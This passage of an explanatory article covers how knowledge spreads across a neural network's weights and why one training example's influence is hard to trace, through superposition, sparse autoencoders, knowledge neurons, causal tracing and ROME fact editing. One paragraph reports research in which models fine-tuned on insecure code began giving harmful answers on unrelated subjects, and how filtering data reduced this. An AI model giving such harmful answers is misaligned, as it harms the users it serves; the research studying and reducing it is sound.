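# Distributed knowledge in large neural networks and the difficulty of tracing one training example's influence

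## What one training example does to a model

Knowledge in a neural network is distributed, meaning that each thing the network has learnt depends on many of its internal numbers, and each number contributes to many things it has learnt. This makes it hard to tell what any one training example contributed. A language model's developer can in principle list every document used in training and read every number in the finished model, but still can't look up what the model learnt from a particular document. Training data attribution is the field of research that tries to determine these contributions, mostly by estimation.

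### One training step

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed function to produce its activation. Activations vary with the input, but the weights (or parameters) are fixed after training, so anything the network retains from training must be in the weights. Most interest is in foundation models, which developers train on broad data at large scale and then adapt to many tasks. GPT-3, an early foundation model that generates text, has 175 billion weights.

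Training starts from random weights and runs through the training examples (documents, sentences or images). For each example, a loss function measures how wrong the network's output was. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) at every position in a text, and its loss is high wherever it gave a low probability to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training step then moves every weight a little in the direction opposite to the gradient. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) gives the new value of a weight as its old value minus the learning rate (a small constant) times that weight's entry in the gradient.

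Small numbers show what this involves. Take a linear layer with three inputs and two outputs, and so six weights. In such a layer the gradient has a simple form, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, use to speed up their attribution software: the entry for each weight is the gradient at the output it leads to, times the input it reads from. Suppose a training example arrives at the layer as the input (1, 2, 0.5), and the gradient at the two outputs is (0.1, −0.2), meaning that the loss would fall if the first output were lower and the second higher. With a learning rate of 0.1 and some arbitrary starting weights, the step looks like this:

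| Weight | Before | Gradient entry | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 to output 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.490 |
| input 2 to output 1 | −0.30 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 | −0.320 |
| input 3 to output 1 | 0.80 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.795 |
| input 1 to output 2 | 0.20 | −0.2 × 1 = −0.20 | 0.220 |
| input 2 to output 2 | 0.40 | −0.2 × 2 = −0.40 | 0.440 |
| input 3 to output 2 | −0.60 | −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.10 | −0.590 |

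All six weights change. For the same input, the outputs move from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.2475, 0.805), the direction that reduces the loss. The same rule applies to the 16 million weights in a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, and a foundation model has many such layers.

Every other input passes through those six weights too. The input (2, 0, 1) was not used in the step, but its outputs shifted by −0.025 and +0.05. The outputs for (2, −1, 0) did not change. The shift depends on the overlap between the new input and the training example, measured by their dot product, which is 1×2 + 2×0 + 0.5×1 = 2.5 for the first input and 1×2 + 2×(−1) + 0.5×0 = 0 for the second. Whole networks behave in a similar way, but the overlap is between the gradients of two examples. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning in language models, points out that these overlaps are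 rarely zero in practice, so an update on one example helps or harms others.

In a real language model, the spillover can be strange. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 mostly odd texts, then trained other models on them one text at a time. One text was a fantasy about hurricanes that ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model was more likely to use "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker for prompts unrelated to colour. Spillover could be predicted from the probability the model gave a text's key word before training. Texts whose key word had a probability below about one in a thousand spilled over, and the others hardly did. However, each text took one of eight places in the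 batch for 20 to 40 consecutive steps, whereas a document in ordinary training may appear once among millions.

### How the updates mix

If training stopped after a single step, the example would be easy to find. Subtracting the old weights in the table from the new ones gives, for each output, a multiple of (1, 2, 0.5), which is the input itself. After a second step on a different example, the total change is the sum of two such patterns, and infinitely many pairs of examples would give the same sum. Even for a single weight, a net rise of 0.02 may be a fall of 0.01 and then a rise of 0.03, or a rise of 0.05 and then a fall of 0.03, and it is impossible to tell which from the final value.

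In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained GPT-2-type language models with 124 million weights each, tiny by current standards, in runs of 9,536 steps. Each step used a batch of 256 rows of text, with 1,024 tokens per row. Every weight in a finished model is therefore its random starting value plus 9,536 changes, each combining the effects of 256 rows, for a total of about 2.4 million rows.

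A developer who logged every example's contribution to every update could subtract one example's share at the end, but the result would not be the model that training without the example would have produced. Stein and Raidl stress that each gradient depends on the current values of all the weights. Removing an example from step 200 slightly changes the weights at step 201, which changes the gradient there, and so on to the end of the run. Subtracting the example's logged share would therefore leave in place the changes it caused in every later update.

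The order of the examples matters for the same reason. Suppose a model consists of a single weight, starting at 0, and each training step moves it halfway to a target. Example A has target 1 and example B has target 0. Training on A then B takes the weight to 0.5 and back to 0.25, while training on B then A leaves it at 0 and then takes it to 0.5, so the same data produce different models. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) surveys the ways in which training depends on its own history, including example order and the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Common optimisers keep a running average of past gradients, so an example's gradient continues to change the weights in later steps. With a decay factor of 0.9 per step, a gradient's share in the average halves in about seven steps; with 0.999, halving takes nearly 700.

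A training example can even have opposite effects at different times. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) illustrates this with a network learning about animals, where an example that helps it learn "dog" early in training may later hurt its ability to tell a poodle from a terrier. A complete description of an example's effect therefore includes when the model was trained on it and when the effect was measured.

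### Local and distributed codes

This mixing would matter little if each weight served only one piece of knowledge. A network can be built that way by giving each concept its own unit and activating only that unit. Training on one concept would then leave the weights for the others unchanged. In the worked example, an input of (0, 1, 0) would have changed only the two weights leading out of the second input, because the other four gradient entries would have been zero.

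Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this one-unit-per-concept scheme a local representation in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. They also described the alternative, a distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each concept and each unit helps represent many concepts.

Olah (2023), in a note also titled *Distributed Representations*, compares local and distributed codes using an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which four shapes in four colours make sixteen objects. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each object. A code with one neuron per colour and one per shape needs eight, and it represents a red square by firing the red and square neurons together. Four neurons are enough if each object has its own pattern of on and off, since four neurons have sixteen such patterns.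 No neuron in this last code means anything by itself. Each is on for eight of the sixteen objects, so a training step on red squares adjusts weights that seven other objects also use. Losing one neuron from the local code wipes out one object, whereas losing one of the four makes every object indistinguishable from one other. Olah calls the strategy behind the four-neuron code superposition, which means packing more features into a layer than it has neurons.

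On the 1986 account, the pattern for a memory is not present anywhere in a distributed network while the memory is not in use. The connection strengths allow the network to re-create the pattern when given a suitable cue, but each connection helps to store many patterns, so it is "impossible to point to a particular place" that holds any one of them. Learning a new item makes very small changes to a very large number of weights. The effects of these changes add up for the item itself, mostly cancel for unrelated items, and partly carry over to similar ones, as the dot products above suggest. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it will also become more likely to predict that gorillas do. The 1986 account presents this automatic generalisation as a main attraction of the scheme, but it makes the fact about gorillas hard to trace to a source, because no training example contained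 it.

They also tested the idea on a network of 80 units, 20 of them in the middle layer, which learned to link 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings with 99.9% accuracy. Removing any one middle unit slightly raised the error rate for several words but didn't erase any word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word. In a second test, they added noise to the connections of the middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network with a few of the words left out. The omitted words also improved substantially, although their meanings had no relation to the others, because the same weights encoded all the words.

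Results from a network of 80 units are weak evidence about a network with billions of weights. The authors also expected large networks to have separate modules for very different kinds of material, with knowledge distributed within each module rather than across the whole network. They called this arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Experiments are needed to determine how far it holds in today's models.

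### Two questions about one example

People who ask what a model took from a document may want to know where in the weights the document's trace lies, or what the model would do differently had it been trained without the document. In a purely local network, the two answers would nearly coincide, since the document would have its own unit and switching that unit off would show the difference. In a distributed network, answering one question does not answer the other. Research is divided along a similar line. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates component attribution, which traces a behaviour to neurons or layers, from data attribution, which traces it to training data. The simplest measure for data attribution is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the model's behaviour after retraining without the example.

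Speck and Shepard measured the effect of a single training example directly. They trained pairs of models that were bit-for-bit identical until step 200, then replaced one row of text in one model's batch and let both runs finish. The new row contained a 194-token passage. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a given passage predicted it better than models that had seen a different one in its place, by about 0.04 nats per token, or roughly 4% more probability for each token. By the end of training, they could no longer detect this advantage. The final test was sensitive enough to detect an effect of the original size for only one of the two prose passages, so some of the other passage's effect may have survived.

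The distance between the paired models' weights, by contrast, was tiny at first and grew until about the middle of the run. It ended at 44% of the distance between models trained from different random starting points, even though only one row of training text differed within each pair. Yet the paired models behaved almost alike on ordinary text, and the distance was much the same whether the passage in that row was fluent prose or random keyboard characters. The experiment used one small model and made the swap at one point in training, and the model might well have retained a passage that appeared repeatedly. The result is still a strong reason not to treat movement in the weights as a measure of influence.

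Different people need different questions answered about training data. An engineer whose model keeps giving a false answer wants to know which documents to fix or drop, which means asking how the model would behave without them. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists diagnosing such failures among the field's uses, along with checking the factual basis of generated text and complying with copyright and privacy rules. An auditor may need to know whether a worrying behaviour came from a particular source. Rights holders may want to know both whether the weights contain something that amounts to a copy of their work and whether a given output would have been different without it. The second question also matters if a developer wants to share out money according to what each work contributed. Someone who wants their personal data removed from a finished model is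 in the hardest position. Deleting the file from the training set does not change the weights, and to change them a developer needs to know where to edit or have a good idea of how the model would have turned out without that person's data.

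## Why concepts are spread across many neurons and weights

Training rarely produces a network in which each concept has its own neuron. Some neurons in image models respond to a single clear property, such as a curve. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. For example, one feature could be that the text is in French. Networks usually represent features as directions in the space of activations. A layer of 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 numbers for each input, which are the coordinates of a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons, and the further the point lies along it, the more strongly the feature is present.

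### Why sharing neurons lowers the loss

Training reduces the loss and does nothing to keep neurons tidy. Sharing neurons can reduce the loss in two quite different ways.

First, features combine, which Olah calls composition. In the code with one neuron per colour and one per shape, each neuron still has a single meaning, and the network applies what it learns about red from squares to circles.

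Second, there are too many features for each to have its own neuron. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, contrasts the thousands of dimensions in each layer of a language model with the millions of concepts the model seems to represent. Any one passage involves only a few of those concepts, so features that rarely occur together can share neurons through superposition, although this occasionally causes mix-ups.

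*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features each occur independently with probability p and the layer can hold only one number. If that number represents only the first feature, the output is wrong by 1 whenever the second occurs, so the average squared error is p. Alternatively, the two features can share the number, with +1 for the first and −1 for the second. The sign then identifies the feature unless both occur at once, when they cancel to 0 and the output misses both. This produces a squared error of 2 with probability p², so the average error is 2p², which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. For features that occur 5% of the time, sharing cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

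Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. If n features can occur in any combination, there are 2ⁿ combinations, but m on/off neurons have only 2ᵐ patterns, so n cannot exceed m. If only one feature occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent up to 2ᵐ features. Language falls between these two cases.

Superposition makes a training example's influence harder to trace than composition does, because the side effects may also fall on unrelated concepts that use the same neurons. Under composition, they fall on related concepts, which a person could guess.

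### How many directions fit

A space of m dimensions can hold only m directions at exact right angles to each other. If the angles may differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m, because the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is a sum of m small terms, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√m, which is 0.7 in two dimensions but only 0.016 in 4,000.

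In m dimensions, the chance that two random directions overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Therefore, at least e^(mε²/4) directions can fit without any pair overlapping by more than ε. If ε is 0.1, every pair is within 6 degrees of a right angle. At least about 22,000 such directions fit in 4,000 dimensions, and about 72 billion fit in 10,000.

Small overlaps between features add up when many features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how wide a layer must be for a weighted sum of its activations to recover each feature to within a fixed error. With n features, at most k of them active at once, a width proportional to k² log n is enough, and nearly that much is necessary. Doubling the number of simultaneously active features therefore takes about four times as many neurons, while squaring the total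 number of features takes only twice as many.

More elaborate decoding methods can work with narrower layers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an account of Anthropic's search for features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, links superposition to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. With compressed sensing methods, the required width grows roughly with k rather than k², but these methods solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a single layer of a network cannot do.

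### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training actually finds such arrangements, using networks so small that they could choose all the features themselves. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n. The network then tries to rebuild the input from them:

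x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the sum of the features' squared errors, each multiplied by that feature's importance. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of directions i and j, so it gives how much feature j leaks into the reading of feature i.

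Without the ReLU, the network never used superposition. It kept the m most important features and dropped the others, whatever the sparsity. With the ReLU, the result depended on sparsity. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the network did the following:

- With no sparsity, it gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and lost the other three.
- At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions.
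- At 90% sparsity, it stored all five as a pentagon.

The ReLU makes the difference because it erases negative leakage at no cost, and a negative bias lets it erase small positive leakage too.

The switch between arrangements is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying how sparse the features were and how important the second was relative to the first. Each network ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two in opposite directions along it. Each arrangement has its own loss curve, and where two curves cross, the best solution jumps from one arrangement to the other, which the researchers call a phase change.

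They also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature received. The fractions clustered at a few values, each matching a geometric shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
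| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Elhage and colleagues suspect that these neat shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model, and their other results may matter more for tracing. Features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions where there was room, while features that never occurred together tended to interfere with each other. During training, features jumped between these fractions and swapped places, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did. The arrangement in a finished network may therefore differ from the one in place when the network trained on a given example.

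### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Number the features 1 to 5 around it, so that neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and suppose that an active feature always has the value 1. Give each direction a squared length of 1.447 and each output a bias of −0.447. A feature then contributes 1.447 to its own reading, 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447 to each neighbour's, and 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171 to the other two. Adding the bias and applying the ReLU gives these readings:

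| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because the bias cancels the leakage to its neighbours and the extra length makes up for the bias. When two neighbouring features are active together, each increases the other's output, so both outputs are too high. When features 1 and 3, which are 144 degrees apart, are active together, each gets 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which the ReLU turns into 0. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.447 from each, so its output after subtracting the bias is 0.447, even though it is absent.

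These failures are rare if the features are sparse. When each feature is active 5% of the time, as in one of the pentagon experiments, two or more are active on only about 2% of inputs. But the model also reproduces weak features inaccurately, even when only one is active. A feature with value 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and one below 0.31 comes out as zero.

Changing one weight can affect several features. The network has ten weights, two for each feature. If feature 1's direction lies along the first axis, its weights are 1.203 and 0. Raising the 1.203 by 0.1 makes feature 1 read 1.25 when it is the only active feature, and features 2 and 5 wrongly read 0.04. Feature 1 also wrongly reads 0.04 when feature 2 or feature 5 is the only active one. With a local code, the same change would affect only feature 1.

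A training step can weaken the reading of a feature that the training example does not contain. Suppose the next example contains features 1 and 3. The ReLU sets both of their readings to zero, so neither contributes to the gradient, and only the false reading of feature 2 does. With a learning rate of 0.1 and equal importance for all features, the step shortens direction 2, lowers feature 2's bias and pushes directions 1 and 3 away from direction 2. Afterwards, feature 2 on its own reads 0.75 instead of 1, and features 1 and 3 on their own each fall to 0.93. Someone looking for the cause of feature 2's weaker reading would be unlikely to suspect this example.

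### Polysemantic neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. The first number in the pentagon's hidden layer is an example, since all five features change it. Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition, although people often treat them as proof of it.

If two features each have their own neuron and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back would separate the features perfectly. As Shi and colleagues point out, this layer is not in superposition, because superposition concerns overlap between features, not how individual neurons respond.

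Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to the same neuron, and training left them there. Nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a real language model comes from chance and how much from having too few neurons.

Labelling neurons by inspection is unreliable. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed people sets of sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. The readers found a pattern in 80% of these sets and in 82% of the sets for random directions in the model's activation space, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

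### How far the toy result carries over

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize" from their toy models to real networks. They had chosen the toy models' features themselves, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Their basic model also only had to copy its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

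The most direct measurements are of a language model's last weight matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A model may have more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows must overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. As the number of dimensions m grew, the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, as their toy model predicted. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1.

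This is good evidence that tokens share dimensions in the final matrix. But random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the result does not show that training arranged the rows in any special way. The study also treated each token as a feature and did not measure the intermediate layers, where most of the processing happens.

Other evidence is indirect. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) switched off single neurons that respond to a particular kind of text. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. This suggests that larger models depend less on any one neuron, but either superposition or backup neurons could explain why.

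Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied models that began to give harmful answers on other subjects after training on insecure computer code. They proposed that strengthening one feature also strengthens overlapping features, whose directions are nearby. In one small model, they removed the half of a mixed training set closest to features for toxic content, and harmful answers fell from 87 to 57. Removing the same number of examples at random did less, but filtering with another language model worked about as well as the feature-based method. The result supports the idea that overlap predicts some spillover, but does not show that overlap is the only cause.

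Shi and colleagues found no study that had counted more recoverable features than neurons in a middle layer of a trained network. Such a count would be the decisive test. Some features do not fit the toy model's assumptions. For example, certain models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions instead of one direction. The safest conclusion is that superposition can arise from ordinary training and probably does in language models, but its extent and geometry there are unknown.

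### What sparse autoencoders recover

If a layer's activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, it might be possible to work out the list. Researchers attempt this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network. They record a model's activations on a large amount of text and train the autoencoder to rebuild each one as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary often has many times more directions than the layer has neurons. People or other models then label each direction based on the texts that activate it.

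The method works on large models. Researchers have trained dictionaries of 16 million directions for GPT-4 and about 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers raised or lowered the strength of some of the Claude directions, the model's output changed as the labels suggested, although the published examples were chosen from the successes.

In a more controlled test, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify people's professions from data in which gender predicted the answer perfectly. A person then read the labels of 67 directions that the classifier relied on in a small model and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. The classifier's accuracy on its worst group rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off random directions made no difference.

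Finding some useful directions is much easier than finding all the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, one standard design explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK, a design that allows a fixed number of active directions per input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as is realistic, TopK found 43% and the other three designs found 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. Missing rare features is a serious weakness for tracing, because a single document often contributes something rare.

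In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data in which some features occurred only alongside others. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features.

On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions whose key parts were fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted versions did about as well on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels fitted and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted editing. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features. Some harder tests can distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones, including one that requires precise control of the model's behaviour with a few edits.

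Even a well-labelled direction can fail to activate on some inputs that fit its label. In a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a direction for words beginning with S that stayed inactive on the word "short". A separate direction for "short" represented the first letter instead. Using one direction instead of two lowers the penalty, so the training objective encourages such gaps.

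Dictionaries can also change from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models with massive activations (a few extremely large values) and found that on average 47 of a dictionary's 50 most important directions had no match in a second run. These values can put up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction, which each run breaks up differently. Training the autoencoder without that direction and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top directions that matched from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Some of the instability therefore comes from a fixable flaw in the method.

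### Activations and weights

Sparse autoencoders analyse activations, but a training example changes the weights. A concept can be spread across activations and weights to different degrees. A layer of m neurons can represent a number of features that grows exponentially with m, provided few are active at once. Computing new features from them requires more neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that a network of fixed depth that must be able to perform any task in certain families of logical tasks can compute at most about m² features, which is roughly the number of weights in one layer.

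A feature confined to one or a few neurons can still depend on many weights. Suppose one neuron responds only to French text. In a layer with 4,000 inputs, that neuron has 4,000 incoming weights, and its inputs depend on the weights of earlier layers. A developer who found the neuron could tell when the model is processing French, but not which weights a particular French document changed.

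## Searching the weights for a single fact

A language model given the words "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" will normally continue with "German". Something in its weights makes that answer more likely than "French" or "English", and researchers have spent years trying to locate it. They usually write a fact as a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and an object (German). A search succeeds if it finds a small part of the network that the model needs for this fact and for little else.

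Nearly all of these searches use transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the prompt, and each layer updates it in two steps. Attention first adds information from other tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Its first weight matrix computes the activations of several thousand neurons, and its second uses those activations to compute what to add to the hidden state. The searches began with the MLPs because Geva and colleagues (2021) had shown that they behave somewhat like a lookup table, in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second adds a response to it.

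### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual neurons that express a fact. They used BERT, which fills in blanks in sentences and has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. For each fact they took several differently worded prompts, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up the estimated changes in the probability of the right answer. They kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of the prompts, to exclude those that responded to the wording.

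Dai and colleagues' search left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number was small partly because they adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five. Facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. Doubling the neurons' activations raised the probability of the right answer by 31% on average. Setting them to zero lowered it by 29%, so the answer kept most of its probability without them. When the researchers rewrote the neurons' outgoing weights to replace one answer with another, the new answer ranked first in only 34% of cases, though the same change to random neurons never worked.

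Later tests raised doubts about whether such neurons store facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT it picked out one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those", so the method finds neurons that affect word choice, whether or not a fact is involved. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, repeated the search in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Eight neurons ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, and switching off each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh concluded that these neurons adjust predictions that other parts of the model have already made. That result covers one layer of one small model, and Balogh leaves open whether it applies to BERT.

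### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took a different approach. They damaged the model's processing of the subject and then repaired it one piece at a time. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on the same prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its hidden states.
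2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject before the first layer, which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs measures how much that hidden state matters. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of how much each hidden state matters.

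The researchers ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a hidden state in the last layers, near the end of the prompt, helped a lot, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from there. They also found an unexpected second site at the last token of the subject, where restoring the state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLPs' contributions around this site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the answer to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could hold any fact equally well.

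This kind of trace locates activations, not weights. If a hidden state restores "Seattle", the information has reached that point, but weights in any earlier layer may have supplied it.

### Rewriting one layer

To test the weights themselves, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single matrix, the second one in a chosen MLP. They treated this matrix, W, as a memory that returns a certain output, the value v, for a certain input, the key k. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

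1. It finds the key by averaging the MLP's neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short random texts that end with the name.
2. It searches for a value that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that token, while barely changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes the matrix so that the key returns the new value:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

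The matrix C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, and it steers the edit away from directions that other inputs use heavily.

In the six-weight layer from the first worked example, the starting weights turn the input (1, 2, 0.5) into the output (0.3, 0.7). Changing that output to (1.35, −0.35) means adding (1.05, −1.05). The input's dot product with itself is 5.25, and 1.05 / 5.25 = 0.2. If we ignore C, the edit therefore adds 0.2 × (1, 2, 0.5) to the weights leading to the first output and subtracts the same amounts from those leading to the second. All six weights change, as in an ordinary training step, and the outputs for the overlapping input (2, 0, 1) shift by 0.5 and −0.5. The matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million weights, and one edit changes nearly all of them, so even when ROME works perfectly, it ties a fact to a layer rather than to a few weights.

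This editing method works well on simple tests. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false statements, and inserted 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL one at a time. The new answer became more likely than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answer should have stayed the same, the original answer was still ahead 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. Ordinary further training on the false statement also inserted it reliably, but the original answer then stayed ahead for similar subjects only 40% of the time.

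The edits are narrow, though. Changing what a model says about the Space Needle does not change what it says about landmarks in Seattle, so Meng and colleagues needed a separate edit for each direction. Niu and colleagues found that edits often failed on reversed statements and on synonyms, such as "tooth pain" for "toothache". They also cite an earlier evaluation in which edits carried over to about 90% of simple rephrasings but only about 50% of questions about consequences. For example, after an edit changed where someone studied from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should have said they studied in Boston instead of Dublin. Niu and colleagues call the idea that MLP weights store facts "at best, an oversimplification". If an edit changes one answer but not its consequences, that is weak evidence that the edit replaced a stored fact.

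### Does the location predict where editing works?

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. They traced each fact and then applied ROME at each of nine layers. At all but the last of these, the average edit achieved more than 96% of the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability.

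Tracing did not help to choose which layer to edit. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers trace strength and editing success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Nearly every edit worked, which may have left little variation to explain, but the conclusion also held when Hase and colleagues used other measures of success, repeated the test on GPT-2 XL, and erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Across all the variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggested that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Their tests used only short English prompts and two models that are small by current standards.

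Tracing and editing can still agree on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both analyses for Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. On average, both methods singled out MLPs in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject.

But the average is a poor guide to any particular fact. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), researchers edited 82 facts in English in Llama 3.1 8B and compared seven layers to find where each edit came closest to the change that the same fact needed in another language. For Hindi, the best layer ranged from 4 to 24, and no single layer was best for more than 27 of the 82 facts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists, among the field's open problems, where facts reside and how they spread across layers.

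### Several routes to the same answer

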